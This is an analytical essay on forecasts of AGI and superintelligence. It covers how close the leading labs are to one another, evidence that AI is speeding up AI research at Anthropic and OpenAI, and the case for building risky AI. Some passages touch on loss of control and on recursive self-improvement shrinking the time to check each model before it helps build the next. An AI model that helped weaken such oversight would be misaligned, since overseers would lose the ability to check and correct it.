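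These forecasts are easier to compare as calendar dates, because the number of years remaining should shrink each year even if the forecaster learns nothing new. The December forecast covers the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, and the October forecast covers October 2028 to October 2029. In ten months, the start of the range moved about two years earlier and the end about six, so he was more optimistic and, with a narrower range, more confident.

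Hassabis's forecasts haven't all moved in one direction. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that in June 2025 he was already talking about AGI helping people to colonise the galaxy from 2030. This is compatible with his other forecast if 2030 was the near end of his range. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) says he shortened his estimate from 5–10 years to 3–5 years at the start of 2026, but Free Press Journal notes that other outlets give longer figures for those months.

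New evidence explains some of the change. Tom's Guide links Hassabis's confidence to progress in autonomous agents, which he described in May as a practice run for AGI. Agents did improve a great deal in 2026. 澎湃新闻 also cites his drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, which claimed in February to predict how drugs bind to proteins more than twice as accurately as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's protein model, in the hardest cases. The company raised $2.1 billion in May. But the claim and the funding both came before the June forecast, so they can't explain why he shortened it again by October, and they are weak evidence about *general* intelligence.

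After Google's developer conference in May, Hassabis acknowledged that he had intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. It would be unfair to conclude that he invented his shortest forecast, two to three years, since he was talking about his language rather than his dates and gave that forecast five months later. But his tone is now poor evidence of what he believes, and he has given little public explanation for changing his forecast in October. That month, Tom's Guide still listed the shortcomings he had named in April, including poor memory, as unsolved.

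Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast. Legg wrote at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by then. Hassabis has moved his own forecast most of the way toward 2028.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Musk has the worst record, partly because he makes so many forecasts. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, provided there was enough electricity and hardware. Euro2day's *Ελον Μασκ* relays this from the Financial Times. He later moved the forecast to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, according to Báo Mới's *Elon Musk dự đoán trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

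Musk's date for AI exceeding all of humanity combined has moved back by about a year each year. In 2024 he expected it within five years, by 2029, and he later said 2030. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told The Economist it was about five years away. Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) describes that forecast only as AI surpassing human intelligence, which sounds much easier to reach. One of his older forecasts, AGI by 2029, is still open, according to Sia.ru's *Маск*.

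Four months after the Economist interview, Musk declared that superintelligence was here. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* quotes him welcoming everyone to the "Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was reacting to news that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that he named no model that had reached superintelligence and gave no specific evidence. Three months earlier, in August, he had forecast that AI would need until the end of 2027 to match people at digital work.

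OpenAI's research intern is a better test, because the company set the date 11 months ahead and explained the goal before the deadline. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern, due by September, that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

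The announcement describes an intern that does well-defined tasks "under human direction", a weaker claim than autonomy. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Gear Live (2026) fairly compares this to a company grading its own homework, though human interns need direction and correction too. OpenAI seems to have met its date for something useful and roughly intern-like, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as agents taking on limited pieces of work while people decide what needs doing, which is still a long way from an automated researcher.

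It's too early to judge Amodei's main forecast, since the earliest date it allows is January 2027. Anthropic was more specific in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is impressive progress towards powerful AI in mathematics, but Amodei's definition covers most other fields too. Anthropic had begun writing about 2028 by May 2026, as Jeffrey Ding pointed out.

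Amodei did worse with a narrower forecast. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but he hadn't limited the forecast to those companies.

Zuckerberg also set a nearer target. In the June 2025 memo that created Meta Superintelligence Labs, he wrote that its next generation of models would "get to the frontier in the next year or so", as quoted in Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. Seventeen months later, Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* still placed Meta's models behind the leaders.

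Some of Altman's forecasts are so vague that they could hardly be wrong. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that models in 2026 could be "quite surprising", and that he would be very surprised not to see extraordinarily capable ones by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). Models did surprise people in 2026. His promise to TIME is due at the end of December, and Altman could fulfill it by agreeing with OpenAI's president, who already says he believes the company has reached AGI. On December 1 Altman told an Amazon conference that progress would speed up again in 2027, but Business Standard reports no AGI date from the talk.

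### What people outside the companies expect

Outside forecasters mostly give later dates, though they disagree with one another by more than the developers do.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

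AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that they forecast an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's previous survey. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since a job is made of tasks. The 69-year difference between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many of the researchers had no settled forecast.

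Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The main tests for the weaker version are exams, conversation and a video game, while the stronger one also has to direct a robot to assemble a model car. The robot task probably accounts for much of the four-year difference.

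The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. At the end of 2025 the group pushed back its forecast for fully automated programming by several years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead adopted a faster trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

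Forecasters with no AI to sell can also be wrong. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute now thinks its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Its panel answered the AGI question before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, and AI Impacts' researchers answered more than two years before that. Both groups would probably give earlier dates if asked again today, though it's hard to believe their dates would be as early as 2028.

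### Can current methods get there?

Alexandr Wang has given the fullest recent argument that developers already have most of what they need. He starts with OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 solved the hardest problems in a leading American school mathematics competition. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang thinks those problems took more raw intelligence than most engineers and businesspeople use at work. So the models had enough intelligence for those jobs but lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skill. Developers spent the next two years supplying these and got strong programming, hacking and general-purpose agents. Now a model has helped with what may be the hardest problem in mathematics, and Wang expects the same in nearly every other field, including AI research.

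This is a serious argument, but it treats intelligence as a single quantity, so that passing the hardest test in one field implies enough ability for all the others. Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that software can check a proof step by step, which isn't possible for a business strategy or a theory of ageing. (Mathematicians hadn't finished checking the Riemann proof when Wang wrote, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* still called the hypothesis unsolved.) Even if Wang is right, the practical gaps took about two years to fill last time, and the same pace would put superintelligence in late 2028, later than "arriving" suggests.

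Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the idea of a single scale. In reply to Musk, he said that superintelligence had supposedly arrived, yet no car could drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Others replied that robotaxis already carry passengers, and that the 17-year-old had been learning about the world for 17 years. Both objections are reasonable, and driving isn't obviously part of superintelligence. LeCun's stronger point is that people can master something new from very little experience, while a system that needs vastly more data will struggle wherever data is scarce.

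LeCun has argued for years that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works. He has since founded a company to build systems that do, so he also has a financial interest in the argument. In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Marcus is one of the few people on either side to have made a bet with clear terms. In late 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten difficult tasks, including Nobel-quality discoveries made with little human help. Marcus loses if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

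OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that these models would reach AGI. Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less certain. In an essay summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he says researchers disagree on whether existing designs can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming new concepts. He also expects larger models to run into shortages of good data, diminishing returns and physical limits on infrastructure.

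Genewein thinks that quantity alone could carry AI some way past AGI. He estimates that the effective compute behind AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Cheaper hardware contributes about 1.5-fold a year and better training algorithms three- to sixfold. Multiplied together, these give at least 4.5-fold, and rising investment supplies the rest. Even if investment stopped growing, effective compute growing 4.5-fold a year would increase more than three million times in ten years. Genewein says that an intellectual task needing $1 billion of computing today might therefore cost $1,000 in ten years. Millions of copies of an AGI could then work together, though they would lose time to coordination and pass errors to one another, and their numbers might not give them every ability they lacked.

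The disagreement is partly about whether the missing abilities need new ideas or just better engineering around the same models. In August Nvidia reported a perfect score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. 新智元 reports that Nvidia used Claude Opus 5 without changing its parameters, and added a memory that lasts through the whole task and a second program that intervenes when the model gets stuck repeating itself. Opus 5 on its own had scored 30%. François Chollet, the test's creator, objected that the public games aren't the benchmark, and the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But memory that lasts through a task is close to one of the abilities on Hassabis's list, and Nvidia added it without inventing a new kind of model. Nvidia didn't make the model learn permanently from what it had done, which may be harder.

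### Why an executive's date might be wrong, or right

An executive trying to raise money has a reason to name an early date. 新智元 connects Altman's end-of-2026 forecast to OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, when he would want to have AGI to show investors. That is a guess about his motives, but the timing is convenient. Early dates also help to recruit researchers who want to be there when it happens, and they can get governments to pay attention, as Hassabis said of his own urgent language.

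But going public can also give executives a reason to sound calmer. In May 2026 a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page said Altman and Amodei were softening their warnings about jobs as they prepared to go public. Altman admitted to TIME that people were "pretty negative on AI", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). An executive who says AI will replace most office workers in 18 months invites regulation and public backlash. Until April 2026, the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want that declaration delayed.

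The dates can be biased even if nobody is lying. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years away probably wouldn't have founded a company to build it, or stayed at one for a decade. The leaders also hire from the same small group of researchers and react to the same results, so their similar dates aren't independent evidence. Money doesn't explain every early date, though. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company, and he has forecast some of the earliest dates.

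Executives also know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform, how much compute is coming and when, and which experiments have failed. This should help most with forecasts about their own products over the next year or so, and the record fits that fairly well. OpenAI more or less met its 11-month target for a research intern, while the outside experts' forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad were about five years too late. Meta's promise to reach the frontier shows that inside knowledge doesn't always help. Inside knowledge should help much less with forecasts of AGI in 2029, which may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

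By that standard, OpenAI's March 2028 date deserves more weight than most of the dates in the table, because it concerns the company's own work and OpenAI has already had to report on an earlier stage. But the company hasn't said exactly what would count as failure. It could claim to have met the June plan's goal of automating a significant fraction of its research while still depending on its human researchers.

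## How close are the leaders to one another?

On public tests, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually no more than a few months apart. Most estimates put Chinese models further behind than that. A lead of a few months seldom lasts, but it would matter far more if a company could use its own models to speed up its research and extend a three-month lead until nobody else could catch up.

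### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, can rank the leaders only for a while. Once they all score close to 100%, it can't tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then assumes roughly that

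expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the formula as close as possible to the real results.

This works even for two models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model took tests 1 and 2, a new one took tests 3 and 4, and a third model took tests 2 and 3. The third model's results show how much harder test 3 is than test 2, and that is enough to compare the old model with the new one.

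Epoch's scale uses arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In September 2026, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. That was 17 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier.

Epoch estimates that the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates this pace to April 2024, when growth became about 90% faster, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rate converts it to a gap in time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, four points more than GPT-5, which is equivalent to 3.2 to 3.4 months of progress. Google released it a little over three months after GPT-5, so its score was about on trend.

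The scores are less exact than they look. Epoch's 95% range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, a spread equal to almost six months of progress. Scores can also change as new results come in, even for old models, and developers can train with well-known tests in mind.

These uncertainties matter because the leaders are so close. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* noted GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. By Epoch's count, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. The best score rises by about two points in that time, much less than the uncertainty in a single score, so some of those lead changes may not have been real.

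A second index gives a similar impression. On September 7, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. These points aren't on Epoch's scale, so the conversion into months doesn't apply. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second and found that Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than Google's previous model, Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task.

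### Models the public can't see

Public rankings depend on what companies choose to release. If one company is three months ahead of another but keeps its best model to itself for four months, it will appear to be behind.

Anthropic has better models than the ones it sells. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it let METR study its internal data. METR saw scores for three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). OpenAI also has an internal model beyond GPT-6.2.

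Including internal models changes the trend as well as the ranking. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend once the internal models are included.

Companies can also use far more computing power on a hard problem than a customer would pay for, so a developer may get better results than anyone else, even from a released model. No outsider has tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's internal models side by side, so their true order is unknown.

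### How a small lead could grow

A runaway lead would most likely come from recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps the company build the next one sooner. Rodriguez points out that each round also leaves less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only dozens of top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI. A company whose AI matched them could gain a lot by running thousands or millions of copies. Estimates from interviews with AI researchers range from a two- to a 20-fold increase in the pace of progress. Davidson has suggested that capabilities could improve a thousandfold within a year.

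Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose every doubling of a model's ability also doubles the company's research speed. Then progress accelerates only if each doubling of ability takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each new one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. Progress then slows even though AI is doing more of the research than ever. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress, because faster thinking doesn't produce more chips.

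Even a self-sustaining loop need not produce a runaway lead, because rivals may have such a loop too. If a company is three months ahead while the field advances by 15 points a year, it leads by 3.75 points. If it then doubles its pace and its rival does the same three months later, the gap grows to 7.5 points and stops there. The rival is still three months behind, but both companies now make twice as much progress each month.

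If the rival needs a year instead, the gap reaches almost 19 points, a little more than the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. How long a company can keep its method secret therefore matters as much as the method itself. Anthropic evidently thinks others could copy its method. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions to METR's report, partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

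### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

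There are two reasons for caution about the index. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much Claude speeds it up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with much of the other 74%, so the index could understate the effect.

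Counting code, by contrast, overstates how much research gets done. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but nobody thinks they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

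Anthropic set itself a clearer test, which is whether AI had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said its models hadn't reached that point, and it found no sustained doubling of its pace. On November 5, METR estimated that the pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025.

METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's estimates had been rising too. In September it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold with Claude Opus 5.5, and then 1.7-fold with Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz.

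METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up. It credits AI with about 80% of it, but calls this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The speed-up might be smaller than it looks, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

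The larger difficulty is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. There is some reason to trust it over Anthropic's, since METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research wasn't adequately supported. This time McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic within weeks.

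Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. She may be right, but that wouldn't prove that the feedback loop sustains itself. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors judged that the loops weren't yet strong enough, and METR's finding is compatible with their view. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's scores began to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025. A self-sustaining loop should make scores climb faster and faster, while a one-time improvement in tools could cause a single speedup followed by steady growth. A year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell these apart. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident.

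OpenAI has released data on how its models have sped up its research since the start of 2026. In *Research acceleration: the view inside OpenAI*, its staff warn that recursive self-improvement could become the most important source of AI progress while remaining visible only inside a few companies. But OpenAI's figures mostly measure how well agents do assigned tasks, often with human help. METR hasn't published a comparable study of OpenAI, so this evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI.

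### OpenAI's perplexity curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published a log-perplexity score, which companies usually keep secret. Log-perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results over text the model didn't train on. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, on a geometric average.

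| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argues that progress on a single number, perplexity, has produced most of the surprising new abilities since GPT-2. He also admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

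Pachocki lists four limitations of the measure. Developers use different test text and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. And since no one can predict text perfectly, the score has a floor somewhere above zero. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will reflect larger gains in ability.

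The third limit is serious. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. Anyone watching only this curve would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. The scores then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on. That text was OpenAI's own code, so the curve may also be a poor guide to other subjects.

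Microsoft supplied the one direct comparison between companies. Mustafa Suleyman's team there could use OpenAI's test text, and its model divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's does. MAI-2 Base scored about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had by the summer of 2026. Microsoft may therefore be only about half a year behind in pretraining, but the comparison doesn't cover the later training that makes a model useful. Suleyman calls it a special case, because other developers don't have OpenAI's test text. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

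OpenAI's progress in pretraining and the rise in Anthropic's test scores both sped up sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's speedup mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR attributes much more of Anthropic's speedup to AI. Both may be right, since Pachocki is describing pretraining and METR is describing a model's overall performance. Because both companies accelerated in the same year, the speedups are poor evidence that one is pulling far ahead of the other.

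### From mathematics to AI research

The most striking example of models suddenly getting better at original research is in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before one of them began producing important results. In October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that software could check, and warned that some of the others might contain errors. Anthropic has since proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. That question is related to P versus NP, but the proof doesn't settle P versus NP. Google has published proofs too, according to Mowshowitz.

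The best-known result is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers have a real part of one-half. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. They had worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge suggesting directions and Claude developing arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He credited Claude with specific mathematical ideas and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

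Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to confirm that every step follows from the ones before and that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis rather than something easier to prove. That statement matched the definition already in Mathlib.

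Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Several checking programs written in different languages also accepted the proof. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The proof also covers a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions.

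The proof is therefore very likely correct, although Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. AI researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and a model that can find what mathematicians overlooked might find those too. Mowshowitz accepts that such a jump is possible. But he doubts OpenAI has shown that better pretraining caused the jump in mathematics, because everything else about the models was improving too.

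The proofs show that a model can go beyond writing code to order and contribute ideas that an expert lacked, but they don't show that it can choose worthwhile experiments or learn from failed ones. In July Epoch AI reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research on model training also gives slower feedback than formal proof. Software checked 17 million lines of Lean within a day, but a training method that works in a small experiment can fail in a large one, and the large experiment may take weeks on thousands of chips.

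## Why build what you call dangerous?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at first, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The three leaders kept building AI, and other signatories, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later founded new AI companies.

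Signing the statement and building AI aren't contradictory in themselves. The statement contains no probability and no call to stop. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that it's less likely to if they are the one building it, but the second belief needs an argument.

### If we don't, someone else will

The usual argument is that powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company builds it, that how dangerous it is depends on who builds it, and that the company making the argument would be more careful than whoever took its place. Altman made an early version of this argument in a 2015 email to Musk about Google. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet" of this kind, which it makes on the condition that "powerful AI is coming regardless".

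Amodei has given the fullest defence of the second premise. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, a developer's safeguards determine whether a criminal can use its model to make a biological weapon, and its care in training partly determines whether people lose control of the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but says Amodei merely asserts that good work and moderate caution can make them acceptably small.

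The first premise is true of each company mainly because the others believe it too. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. The rest would also carry on if any other company closed, so all of them may keep building something that none would choose to build if the others stopped. Each company affects how much its rivals hurry, even though it doesn't control them.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careless developer builds superintelligent AI first and 5% if a careful one does. A careful company that joins the race with a one-in-three chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 10% to about 8.3%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and that adds two percentage points to both risks, the overall risk is about 10.3%, slightly worse than if the company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, but the company's case depends on the real ones, which nobody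 knows.

Nearly every founder has believed the third premise, and they can't all be right. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Musk later thought he would be more careful than OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

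OpenAI now offers a version of the argument that doesn't require any one company to be the most careful. It says that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is a real advantage of having several developers at the frontier, but it also means more rivals pushing one another to hurry.

### The race to the top

Competition can lower safety standards even if nobody wants that. A developer that spends three extra months on testing is the only one delayed, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model. It also can't see how much testing its rivals do. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If each company assumes that the others are skimping on safety, each has a reason to do the same.

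Amodei accepts that this happens, but thinks the same market pressures can raise standards. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, and others can adopt them. People who choose Anthropic over other employers also tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Amodei says customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on rivals.

He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension". The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

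Mowshowitz uses this admission against him. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the standards at the top are, and he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can also raise others' standards from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, but says it works less well. The argument therefore supports being good enough to attract researchers and customers, which doesn't require being first.

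Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but has a smaller worry that a candidate might cite a safety practice to please Anthropic, which wants people who fit its culture. The rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice.

There is some evidence that the race can both strengthen and weaken safety commitments. After Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. Giving an evaluator a desk and a login demands far less of a company than holding back a model. Companies would plausibly copy one another's less demanding practices readily and hardly copy the more demanding ones, which may matter most.

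### Keeping AI from authoritarian states

Amodei rejects a complete halt mainly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks such states could use it to dominate their own citizens and other countries. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worried about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist he called a "virtual Bismarck", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

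Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls, and democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, China has nearly caught up, and AI may be used for mass surveillance, automated censorship and military superiority, according to InfoCity's *Манифест Anthropic посвящен борьбе США и Китая за ИИ* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as quoted in The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

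Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doesn't think Amodei has shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

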